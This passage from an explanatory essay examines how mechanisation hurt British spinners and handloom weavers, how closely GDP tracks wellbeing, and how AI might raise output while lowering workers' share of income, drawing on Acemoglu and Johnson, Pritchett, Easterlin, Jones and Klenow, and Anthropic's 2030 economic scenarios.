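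There were no national unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources, including the replies of 1,563 parishes to a government survey published in 1834. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of these parishes and none in 14%. Schneider also compared places that appear both in this survey and in a traveller's reports from around 1770. In the earlier reports, women had regular work in all but one of these places, and people spun in more than 40% of them. By the 1830s, spinning had disappeared from all of them, and women had little or irregular work in half.

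The parish replies do not give an unemployment rate, and other changes in farming may also have reduced women's work. But some parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. Historians who studied only men's wages missed much of this loss.

### The handloom weavers

At first handloom weavers benefited from mechanised spinning, which made yarn cheaper and so made cloth cheaper. People bought more cloth, and merchants needed more weavers. People could learn the work quickly and do it at home with little equipment, so thousands took it up, including many former spinners. In the best years, from about 1780 to 1800, a weaver may have earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

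Mechanisation then reached weaving. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 by 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. The table shows Acemoglu and Johnson's figures for cotton workers, with weekly pay in old pence (12 to a shilling).

| | 1806 | 1820 |
|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 |
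| Handloom weavers' weekly pay | 240 | 99 |
| Factory workers | 90,000 | 126,000 |
| Factory workers' weekly pay | 121 | 124 |
| Average weekly pay in the industry | 200 | 108 |

Cotton was Britain's most innovative industry, yet its average pay fell by almost half in 14 years. In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated how much food a weaver's weekly income had bought. Averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, the amount fell from 281 pounds around 1800 to 103 pounds around 1820. By 1830 weekly pay had fallen to 75 pence. Weavers had petitioned for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses unsympathetic to them described the same decline.

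The power loom was probably not the only cause of the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Average pay in the industry had already fallen to 150 pence by 1815, when there were still only a few thousand power looms and factory pay had hardly changed. The number of handloom weavers kept growing while their pay fell, so competition among them for work probably caused much of the early decline. Power looms then kept their pay from recovering. Only about 43,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850.

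Many handloom weavers stayed at home in 1820 even though factory work paid about a quarter more. They may have had little choice, since factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving that year, and owners often preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Some historians argue that the weavers valued their independence too much to give it up, but we can infer little about that from their staying at home if most of them could not get factory jobs.

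E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) describes what the weavers lost besides money. Handloom weavers largely decided when and how hard to work. Younger children wound bobbins, older ones checked the cloth for faults, the family could eat together when it chose, and "work did not prevent conversation or singing". In the mills, the owners set the hours and the pace, and a weaver who went to work there became "a servant or a 'hand'". The law barred workers from bargaining together for better terms, but factory owners could agree not to hire anyone who had left another local mill.

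Cottage weaving had its own hardships. Families depended on merchants for work, and children worked at home before they worked in factories. Thompson was a Marxist historian who clearly sympathized with the weavers, but Acemoglu and Johnson report that several original sources agree about how much control weavers had over their time. The weavers are therefore a much clearer case of lost autonomy than any in early farming.

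### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, first thought that machinery would help workers. The first edition of his *Principles* (1817) did not mention that it might harm them, and in 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to the third edition, in which he wrote that his opinion had changed considerably.

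Ricardo now argued that an owner might divert money from wages to a machine and earn the same profit from a smaller total output, which would leave less to pay workers with. He wrote in an 1821 letter that if machines could do all the work, nobody would need labour. But he did not want governments to discourage machinery, because he expected capital to go abroad if they did.

Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind. He entered Parliament in 1819 and joined a committee on poor relief. In August that year, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre, soldiers attacked a crowd of perhaps 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Many of them were angry about weavers' pay. The timing fits, but there is no record of Ricardo giving this as his reason. John Barton had made a similar argument in an 1817 pamphlet, and Ricardo had rejected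 it then. Some historians think the new chapter is a smaller change than it seems, because Ricardo still expected higher productivity to increase saving and eventually the demand for labour.

### The case against blaming machines

The strongest objection to blaming machines for low average wages is that Britain had too few machines to explain them. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) points out that in 1830 all the steam engines in Britain supplied only about 160,000 horsepower, as much as 1,000 typical modern cars. Crafts calculates that steam added about 0.02 percentage points to annual productivity growth between 1800 and 1830, and 0.41 points between 1850 and 1870. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13.4% of workers. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, so workers would have received only small pay rises even if the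 gains had been shared fairly.

The record looks even better when population growth is considered. Crafts cites estimates that before industrialisation, Britain's population could grow by just under 0.5% a year without lowering wages. Between 1770 and 1820 it grew by 1.13% a year, which in earlier times would have cut real wages by about 25% through the pressure on land and food that Malthus described. Instead, real wages rose by almost 12%. New technology may therefore have kept British workers from becoming much poorer.

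War and trade policy mattered too. Bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars raised food prices, and from 1815 to 1846 the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept bread expensive. *The Economist* blames politicians rather than machines. Allen sets these explanations aside because his model reproduces the path of wages without them. That isn't a strong reason to dismiss them, since expensive food followed by cheap food would have produced a similar path.

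The American think tank ITIF makes much the same case in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), and adds the burden of war debt. Its evidence is uneven. It quotes Lindert and Williamson's 1983 article to show large material gains after 1820, but Feinstein challenged that article in 1998. It also says that labour productivity growth had reached only about 0.8% a year by 1860. Crafts's figure for 1830 to 1860 is 0.92%, and 0.8% matches an estimate of a different measure, which also accounts for capital and land.

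These arguments rebut the claim that machines held down average wages for half a century, but they do much less to explain the losses of textile workers. Weavers and factory workers faced the same bread prices, yet between 1806 and 1820 weavers' money wages fell by 59% while factory workers' rose slightly. Cheaper grain would have eased the weavers' poverty but not restored their trade. Crafts, who is otherwise sceptical of Engels' pause, calls the effect of mechanisation on some workers devastating.

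The hand-spinners also cast doubt on *The Economist*'s claim that new technology has never put large numbers of people out of work for a long time. The magazine says British unemployment generally remained modest and the number of people in work grew from 4.5 million in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Both could be true while hundreds of thousands of women lost irregular work that historians have rarely counted.

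Output growth and wellbeing therefore diverged during the Industrial Revolution for particular groups and places, above all textile workers and the industrial cities. For the average worker, slow improvement is more likely than decline, but some of the improvement came from working longer hours, and it was small for a period of such famous inventions.

### When and why conditions improved

Workers' wages, health and hours improved at different times. In most estimates, average real wages began growing steadily between the mid-1830s and about 1840. Health in the cities improved later and may have kept getting worse until at least the 1850s. Parliament limited hours in textile mills in stages, restricting them for children and teenagers in 1833, limiting women to twelve hours a day in 1844, and introducing a ten-hour limit for women and teenagers in 1847.

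Technology had begun to create jobs as well as replace them. Railways and heavy industry needed workers to design, repair and maintain equipment, and growing firms needed clerks. Acemoglu and Johnson say these jobs became widespread only after about 1850, and the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) also dates their strongest effect on wages to the second half of the nineteenth century. The change may have begun earlier, since Crafts reports that the share of families in lower-middle-class occupations rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

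Allen gives more weight to investment, which by mid-century had provided enough equipment for wages to keep pace with productivity. Food also became cheaper after Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, especially once American grain arrived in large quantities after 1870. These explanations are compatible, and the wage data alone can't show how much each contributed.

Workers gained political power as well. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and most working men in towns got the vote only in 1867. Trade unions gained secure legal status in the 1870s. These gains came too late to have started the rise in wages, but they may have helped workers keep their share of later growth. The vote probably mattered more for health than for wages, because sewers and clean water required public spending and a family could not buy them with a pay rise.

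## How closely does economic growth track wellbeing today?

The countries that industrialised first are now among the richest, healthiest and best educated. In 2018 about 2 in every 1,000 children in Finland died before their fifth birthday, compared with 129 per 1,000 in Somalia. Defenders of growth say that such gaps matter far more than the flaws of GDP, and that countries rarely close them without becoming richer.

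### Growth and the basics of life

The development economist Lant Pritchett, a leading advocate of this view, calls the link between income and material wellbeing "a fact, but not a theorem" in *The Case for Economic Growth as the Path to Better Human Wellbeing* (2024). Growth could in principle fail to help people, so researchers have to check whether it helps them.

In *Economic growth is enough and only economic growth is enough*, Pritchett and Lewis (2026) compared GDP per person with an index of basic needs across 167 countries. They started with 22 scores for living conditions, health, education and the environment, and rescaled each so that the worst country got 1 and the best got 100. They built the index from the 14 scores that were most closely correlated with the rest, because a country that has more of one necessity usually has more of the others. Using GDP to choose the scores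 would have made the argument circular.

GDP per person accounted for 81% of the variation in the index. The predicted score was 32 at about $2,000 a person, the average for the poorest fifth of countries, and no country that poor scored above 42. The predicted score rose to 87 at about $27,000, roughly the level of Malaysia or Turkey in 2018, and no country that rich scored below 74. Pritchett and Lewis conclude that high income is in practice necessary and sufficient for meeting basic needs, with Equatorial Guinea the one exception.

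The table shows how some of the original scores change, on average, between poorer and richer countries. Higher scores are always better.

| Score | Change from the 5th to the 60th percentile of GDP per person | Change from the 60th to the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | +56.4 | +9.1 |
| Secondary education | +36.3 | +9.6 |
| Nutrition | +33.8 | +14.7 |
| Survival | +32.1 | +3.9 |
| Mental health | +13.3 | −6.5 |
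| Emissions | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| Health risks such as smoking and obesity | −34.8 | −17.8 |

Most of the gains in wellbeing from economic growth come before a country is rich. Devpolicy Blog's *Fewer adjectives, more focus on economic growth for development* (2022) accepts that more growth in the United States, Britain or Australia is unlikely to make much difference to the basics. If AI raised output by 10% in those countries, survival and schooling would therefore probably improve little, but the same percentage gain in a poor country could save many lives.

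The claim that growth is "enough" also applies only to the basics. Pritchett and Lewis left mental health and all five environmental scores out of their index because these did not move closely with the other indicators, though they do not call them unimportant. To test whether their selection mattered, they built 100,000 other indices from randomly chosen indicators. With equal weights, GDP per person explained at least 63% of the variation in each index. With random weights, the lowest figure was 33%, but that index placed three-quarters of its weight on child wasting and air pollution.

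A correlation between growth and wellbeing across countries does not show that growth caused the improvements. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) describes a rival explanation, that the countries which grew first also had better schools and stronger institutions, and were the first to adopt sanitation, worker protections and welfare states. Britain's history gives this some support, since its industrial cities remained unhealthy despite growth until they had sewers and clean water. But sewers are expensive, so growth may be necessary even when it doesn't save lives directly.

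National averages also hide who benefits. Corvalan replies to Pritchett and Lewis that GDP can't show how people experience poverty or which groups remain poor. Pritchett and Lewis respond to a related argument, that targeted programmes matter as much as growth. They report that in countries that greatly reduced poverty, nearly all of the reduction came from higher typical incomes, and changes in distribution added at most a few percent. That is good evidence about the past, when growth did raise typical incomes, but growth from AI may not do the same. Progress may also have become harder. In *What GDP Misses About Global Progress*, the Social Progress Imperative reports that its index of health, education and other social outcomes rose for decades but has levelled off over the last ten years.

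### The Easterlin paradox

Pritchett and Lewis leave out how people rate their own lives. In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study happiness data, noticed that richer people were happier than poorer people at any one time, but Americans had not become happier as the country grew richer. Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) generalize this in *The Easterlin Paradox*, saying that happiness rises with income among and within nations at any one time, but does not trend upward as incomes grow. Happiness here usually means life satisfaction.

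Social comparison could explain both findings. If people judge their income against their neighbours', a pay rise for one person makes that person happier, but a pay rise for everyone makes no one happier. People may also get used to a higher income and start to expect it. Or growth may bring pollution, congestion or weaker communities that offset its benefits.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the Easterlin paradox in 2008. Using data from many more countries, they found that life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, by a similar amount whether they compared countries or people within a country. They found no income above which the relation stopped, and life satisfaction had tended to rise in countries whose economies grew. Japan had been one of Easterlin's main examples of growth without greater happiness, but they pointed out that the Japanese survey had changed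 its questions. They accepted that the United States, where happiness had not risen with economic growth, remained a puzzle.

Easterlin replied that critics had confused short-term swings with long-term trends. People become less satisfied in a recession and recover afterwards, so a survey covering only a few years will show happiness rising and falling with GDP, even if the recession and recovery leave the long-run level of happiness unchanged. For the same reason, Easterlin and O'Connor treat 13 former communist countries separately. Surveys there began after the economy had collapsed, so they recorded a recovery from an exceptional crisis. This precaution is reasonable, but it also removes some of the largest income changes from the data.

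Researchers still debate how closely economic growth tracks wellbeing. O'Connor reviews the long-term evidence, including a study of up to 123 countries, and concludes that faster growth does not durably or meaningfully raise happiness, even in poor countries. Nigeria's GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, yet average life satisfaction fell. India's life satisfaction stagnated despite rapid growth, and Brazil's rose only modestly while its GDP per person more than doubled.

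Studies of individuals show a stronger link between income and happiness. In 2023 Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans in their sample, and levelled off only among the least happy. But Easterlin never disputed that richer people are happier at a given time. Research on 2009 to 2019, summarised by the Economics Observatory, suggests that income affects happiness in rich countries mostly through social conditions, while growth still raises happiness directly in poor ones. The Economics Observatory acknowledges that ten years is a short period for judging long-term trends.

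### Why both sides can cite the same data

Stevenson and Wolfers's relation has the form

S = a + b ln(Y),

where S is average life satisfaction, Y is GDP per person, and a and b are constants. In this equation each doubling of income adds the same amount to life satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters less as people get richer. In 2008 the economist Angus Deaton estimated b at a little over 0.8 across countries, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table uses 0.8.

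| Comparison | Ratio of incomes | Predicted difference in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| A country at $60,000 a person and one at $3,000 | 20 | 2.4 points |
| One country before and after its income doubles | 2 | 0.55 points |
| 30 years of growth at 3% and 30 years at 2% | 1.34 | 0.23 points |

The same relationship between income and wellbeing may produce an enormous gap between rich and poor countries but a difference of only about a quarter of a point between fast-growing and slow-growing countries over 30 years. A change of government, a war or a new survey method could easily hide a difference that small.

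O'Connor writes that even on the largest estimate he and Easterlin obtained, growth would have to be one percentage point higher for about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. After 100 years of such growth, a country would be about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so this seemingly small effect implies that b is about 1, slightly more than Deaton found by comparing countries.

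So some of the disagreement is about what counts as a meaningful effect. Beja (2018), in *Testing the easterlin paradox*, argues that even a statistically significant long-run effect confirms the paradox if it is practically zero. At 2% growth, income doubles in 35 years, and the equation predicts a gain of about half a point. That gain seems well worth having for a whole population, but a government might get it sooner by other means.

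The logarithmic relationship explains only part of the evidence. Brazil's modest rise is roughly what the equation predicts, but Nigeria saw a decline where the equation predicts a gain of about 1.3 points. The estimates for rich and poor countries in the 123-country study were also statistically indistinguishable from zero. The evidence is compatible with a small average benefit from growth that other changes often outweigh. O'Connor cites findings that growth is more likely to accompany rising happiness when inequality is stable or falling and people continue to trust one another. The effect of AI-driven growth on life satisfaction may therefore depend heavily on who receives the income and what happens to their communities.

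### France, the United States and a broader measure of welfare

Another approach keeps economists' usual methods but counts more than output. In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2016) combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into one figure. They imagined someone who must live as a random person in a given country, without knowing how rich they will be or how long they will live. Jones and Klenow then asked what fraction of American consumption would make a random life in the United States equally attractive. In the mid-2000s, France and the United States compared as follows.

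| | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 |
| Consumption per person, including government services (US = 100) | 60 | 100 |
| Life expectancy at birth | 80 years | 77 years |
| Hours worked per person per year, including people without jobs | 535 | 877 |
| Inequality (standard deviation of log consumption) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Welfare (US = 100) | 92 | 100 |

In a simplified version of the calculation, France's welfare as a fraction of the American level, λ, is

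ln λ = ((e_F − e_U) / e_U) × u_F + ln(c_F / c_U) + (v_F − v_U) − ½(σ_F² − σ_U²),

where F and U stand for France and the United States, e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure and σ measures inequality. The calculation starts with France's consumption, at 60% of the American level. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality then add roughly 10 percentage points each, which brings the total to 92%.

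Inequality lowers average wellbeing in Jones and Klenow's measure because they assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption. If one person consumes $10,000 and another $40,000, their average consumption is $25,000, but their average wellbeing is the same as if each consumed $20,000. Inequality therefore lowers their average wellbeing by as much as a one-fifth cut in consumption would if each consumed $25,000.

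Across countries, this welfare measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person. Yet in the 13 countries with detailed data, the typical gap between the two was about 35%. The correlation is high despite these gaps because countries' incomes differ so widely that even a large gap rarely changes their order. Singapore's income was 117% of the American level but its welfare was 57%, mainly because people there consumed less than half of what they produced and worked long hours. Microeconomic Insights' *Growth and well-being* also gives the example of Botswana, where AIDS had cut life expectancy to about 52. Its income was about 20% of the American level and its welfare below 5%.

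The broader measure can also grow faster than income. Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, income grew by an average of 2.1% a year while the broader measure grew by 3.1%, mostly because people were living longer.

Jones and Klenow acknowledge that they leave out illness, the environment, public safety and political freedom. They also apply one set of preferences to everyone. Their measure values time outside paid work whether or not a person chose it, so an unemployed worker's free time counts in France's favour. This would matter if AI reduced working hours by eliminating jobs.

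### Why new goods can make GDP misleading

Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world when he died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. More horses or houses would not have saved him. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) argue that GDP measures this kind of progress poorly, because people get only so much benefit from more of the same goods, and long-run improvement comes largely from new ones.

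A simple example shows how GDP and wellbeing can diverge. An economy at first produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances grows by 1% a year. GDP growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending on each, so it is 3% when people spend half their money on music. As food becomes abundant, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. Without the quartet, growth would have stayed at 5% and GDP would eventually be far higher, even though people would be worse off.

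In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell (2026) accepts that GDP is a good guide to prosperity when comparing countries, or the same country at different times, but argues that it is a poor guide when comparing possible futures, since a future with more new kinds of goods can have slower measured growth. AI could therefore bring explosive growth in prosperity without explosive growth in GDP, or the reverse.

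### Inferring wellbeing from the value of a statistical life

Trammell and Jones propose measuring progress using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. Suppose workers want $1,000 more a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of dying. Ten thousand such workers would receive $10 million in total, and on average one more of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Governments use the VSL to decide whether safety rules are worth their cost. In *Pricing Lives*, Viscusi puts the most reliable American estimates at about $10 million in 2015 dollars.

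The method rests on what a worker gives up by taking the risk. Let W be lifetime utility, meaning how much better the rest of the worker's life is than being dead, and let m be the benefit the worker gets from one more dollar. If the dangerous job is only just worth taking, the expected loss equals the gain:

W / 10,000 = 1,000 × m, so W / m = $10 million.

The VSL is therefore lifetime utility divided by the value of a dollar. It can rise because life has improved or because people have become richer and value each dollar less. To separate these effects, Trammell and Jones need to know how fast the value of a dollar falls.

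They infer this from interest rates. Suppose a saver can turn $100 today into $105 next year, and cares 1% less about next year simply because it is later. If the saver is content with how much they save, $105 next year must be worth as much to them as $100 now, so the value of a dollar must be falling by about 4% a year. In general,

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + ρ − i,

where ρ is the rate at which people discount the future and i is the interest rate. Inflation raises the growth of the VSL and the interest rate by the same amount, so it cancels out. The researchers don't need to list new goods or put a price on clean air, because anything that makes people more eager to stay alive should raise the VSL.

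In Trammell and Jones's preliminary figures for the United States, the value of a statistical life (VSL) grew by 6.0% a year between 1940 and 2024. Adding a discount rate of 1% and subtracting an interest rate of 4.7% gives growth in lifetime utility of 2.3% a year, which compounds to a nearly sevenfold rise over the period. A second series, which assumes that the VSL grows in line with income, gives about a fivefold rise. A conventional calculation from consumption gives only about a doubling.

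But an error of one percentage point a year compounds over 84 years. The table shows how the second series changes when the interest rate is set at different levels above the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government.

| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| Treasury bill rate + 1 point (baseline) | 5.1 |
| + 2 points | 2.2 |
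| + 3 points | 1.0 |
| + 4 points | 0.4 |

With a rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate, the fivefold rise becomes a fall of more than half. Nobody knows exactly which rate is right. Investors accept low returns on Treasury bills partly because the bills are safe and easy to sell, while many households borrow at much higher rates.

In the series with the sevenfold rise, all of the increase came before 1980, and lifetime utility then fell by about a fifth by 2024. This timing is also odd if new goods explain the earlier rise, because personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread during the decline. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, warns that the later figures may mean little, because the estimates up to 1980 use one consistent method for young men, while the 2024 figure is a government number for the whole population. He also notes that the VSL could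 have risen for reasons unrelated to the quality of life, for example because people stopped believing in heaven or learned that dangerous jobs were riskier than they had thought.

The VSL itself is uncertain. Payson, Dwyer and Payson (2026), in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, argue that researchers create an illusion of consensus by taking the median of studies with widely different results. Trammell and Jones call their own calculation "just suggestive", according to Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the fivefold-to-sevenfold rise as a sign that GDP may seriously understate progress, but doesn't mention that the result reverses at a higher interest rate. The argument that GDP undervalues new goods is convincing, but the VSL method can't yet show by how much.

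### The value of free digital goods

Free products allow a more direct test, because researchers can ask people how much they would need to be paid to give one up. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, 2025), where the B stands for benefits, uses such answers to estimate consumer surplus, the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, the sales of those books disappeared from GDP while readers gained. Similarly, people took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of a photo fell from about 50 cents to nothing.

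Brynjolfsson's team worked with Meta, which owns Facebook, to survey about 40,000 people in 13 countries. They offered each person between $5 and $100 to leave Facebook for a month, and one person in 50 had a chance of having the offer carried out, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted $31, and country medians ranged from $11 in Romania to $57 in Norway. The team also asked people to rank Facebook against other products, and estimated that ten digital goods provided $2.5 trillion of benefits across the 13 countries. The benefits were larger relative to income in poorer countries.

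Counting these benefits doesn't always change the growth rate much. In an earlier American study, including Facebook's benefits raised measured annual growth from 1.83% to only 1.87%.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) applied the method to chatbots. In March 2026 they asked 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The average user would have needed $124.50 to do so. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of US GDP. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, reports that the total had reached $183 billion by July, though the average value per user had fallen slightly since March.

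The median user would have accepted only about $11, so a small group who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total. The total may be too low because 12% of respondents refused even $500, but the offers were hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would.

Someone may demand a high price to give up a product they would be better off without. Brynjolfsson cites research finding that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use, and the chatbot study does not account for "digital addiction". A person may also want $50 to leave an app that all their friends use and still wish that nobody used it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that consumer surplus does not establish whose abilities have expanded or whether the gain will last. These surveys are good evidence that GDP misses large benefits, but they have the same problems as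 other methods that treat choices as a measure of wellbeing.

### What this means for judging AI

GDP can understate the benefits of AI and hide its harms. If a free AI tutor replaces a $50 lesson, the lesson disappears from GDP even if the student learns more. If AI-written scams lead families to buy identity protection, that spending raises GDP even though it is a response to harm. GDP growth alone would not show whether AI had helped people.

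In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, the economist Diane Coyle (2026) objects that most economic studies of AI are about how much it will raise productivity, and few are about what the extra productivity will be for. She argues that economic value depends on meeting human needs, not on what a technology can do. Printing transformed Europe, but it makes up about 0.5% of British GDP today, though a scribe in 1450 might have predicted that it would become the main source of economic growth. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. Both became so cheap that people spent their money on other things. In the middle of the 19th century, a person had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late 20th century, less than half a second of work was enough.

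Coyle expects AI to follow the same pattern. If AI makes much thinking work cheap, that work will shrink as a share of the economy, and people will pay relatively more for trust, human relationships and handmade goods. The first part of this prediction fits the history of light and printing and resembles Trammell's point about food and music. The second part is more speculative, since AI may also become a cheap substitute for some relationships.

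Her argument also has a limit that applies to any measure based on spending, because markets respond to needs that people can pay to meet. A drug company may earn more from a slightly better treatment for wealthy patients than from a cure for a disease of the very poor, even if the cure would save many more lives.

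## Is AI likely to raise output while making work and pay worse?

Most people live on their wages, so whether they benefit from higher output will depend largely on how AI affects work and pay. Economists have often assumed that higher productivity eventually raises wages, an idea Acemoglu and Johnson call the productivity bandwagon. They use the handloom weavers to show that this doesn't always happen. In their account, workers gain from automation when it creates new tasks for people or leads related businesses to hire more, and when workers have enough power to bargain for a share.

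### When automation raises wages

An employer deciding whether to hire cares about how much one more worker would add to output, which economists call marginal productivity. Wages tend to follow this figure rather than average output per worker. The two usually move together, but automation can make them diverge. In a factory that runs itself except for one security guard, output per worker is enormous, but a second guard would add almost nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer one much pay.

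For a whole economy, the average wage is

w = s × Y/L,

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and s is the share of income that goes to workers. Many economic models use a formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, that keeps s constant. In those models wages have to rise as fast as output per worker. But automation lowers s, because machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. If s falls by more than output per worker rises, wages fall.

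Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of output a year and receive 60% of it. AI then starts doing a quarter of their work, which cuts their share to 45%, and output rises by 20%. The last column shows what happens if AI also creates new work that only people can do.

| | Before | AI takes over a quarter of the work | AI also creates new tasks for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $10 million | $12 million | $12 million |
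| Workers' share of income | 60% | 45% | 55% |
| Total wages | $6 million | $5.4 million | $6.6 million |
| Average wage | $60,000 | $54,000 | $66,000 |
| Owners' income | $4 million | $6.6 million | $5.4 million |

With automation alone, output per worker rises by 20% and pay falls by 10%. The 100 workers now compete for three-quarters of their old tasks, so employers can fill jobs for less. Output would have to rise by a third just to keep pay at $60,000. Mediocre automation can therefore be worse for wages than excellent automation. Replacing a worker with a barely cheaper machine still eliminates the job, but it doesn't make anyone much richer. Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies".

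New tasks have not always appeared fast enough to make up for automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987, but appeared only about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. Acemoglu and Johnson link the later period to slow wage growth in the United States and to falling real wages for a significant part of the workforce. They acknowledge that economists still dispute how much of this was due to automation.

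Hiring in related work depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. If AI halves the human work in an audit and companies buy twice as many audits, accountants are as busy as before. If companies buy only 50% more, a quarter of the accountants' work disappears. Some of the money companies save will go to other businesses, which may hire, but accountants can't necessarily do those jobs.

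Bargaining matters because employers don't automatically pass on a gain. If the workers in the last column were worth $66,000 each but had to accept $60,000, their employers would keep $600,000 a year. AI could weaken workers' bargaining position by making it cheap to monitor them. An employer who can't see how hard people work has a reason to pay them well, so that they have something to lose by slacking, but constant monitoring removes that reason.

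Acemoglu and Johnson stress that none of this is inevitable. Developers could build AI that gives workers better information for solving problems, such as a tool that helps an electrician diagnose an unfamiliar fault. But a company will usually buy whichever tool lowers its costs most. If that tool replaces workers, a company that declines it may lose customers to competitors that use it.

### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

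In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published a model of the US economy that quantifies several of these conditions. Korinek and colleagues use it to describe three scenarios. They say these are not predictions and assign them no probabilities.

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks. The researchers choose how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for those tasks, how much it raises productivity, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks it creates. In the "substantial" scenario, AI can affect 30% of tasks and people use it on those tasks 40% of the time, so it changes 12% of all work (0.30 × 0.40). The model divides workers into those in "cognitive" jobs (management, professional, sales and office work), about 62% of the total, and everyone else.

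| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI changes | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Part of that work AI does without a person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth in 2030, per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | 0 | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
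| Wage in cognitive jobs | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Workers' share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The substantial scenario adds more than three percentage points a year to growth. For comparison, Coyle notes that broadband added about one point a year to US growth in the late 1990s.

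Average wages rise in all three scenarios. But in the extreme scenario, about 8% fewer people have jobs than without AI, which almost cancels the 9.7% rise in the average wage. Total pay is only 0.5% higher, while income from capital is 81% higher, so nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Among workers, those in cognitive jobs lose 31% of their combined pay, and the rest gain about the same amount.

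Average wages also depend on how quickly firms can build data centres and other equipment. While equipment is scarce, its owners collect high returns. As firms build more of it, returns fall and wages rise, which resembles Allen's explanation of why British wages stagnated and then grew. In the extreme scenario, average wages end up 9.2% lower than they would be without AI if the supply of capital responds slowly, and 30.1% higher if it responds without limit.

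Korinek and colleagues also describe a case close to the $54,000 example. They combine the productivity gains of the substantial scenario with the heavy automation of the extreme one, and assume no new tasks and a slow supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income is about 7% lower. Compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the GDP gain. All the inputs lie within the ranges they use elsewhere in the paper.

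Another assumption, how quickly pay adjusts, affects whether cognitive workers lose mainly pay or mainly jobs. If pay adjusts immediately in the extreme scenario, it falls by 42% in cognitive jobs, and few cognitive workers are unemployed. If it adjusts very slowly, it stays slightly above what it would be without AI, but 24% of cognitive workers have no job.

The model probably understates individual losses. It assumes that someone who moves to a new occupation immediately earns the normal wage there, but in studies of past layoffs, displaced workers typically took pay cuts of 10% to 20% in their new jobs. It also leaves out the damage to other businesses when unemployed people spend less. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists further objections from economists who reviewed the model. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the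 extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show. The model also does not include advances in robotics, which could hurt the electricians and builders whose wages rise so much in the table.

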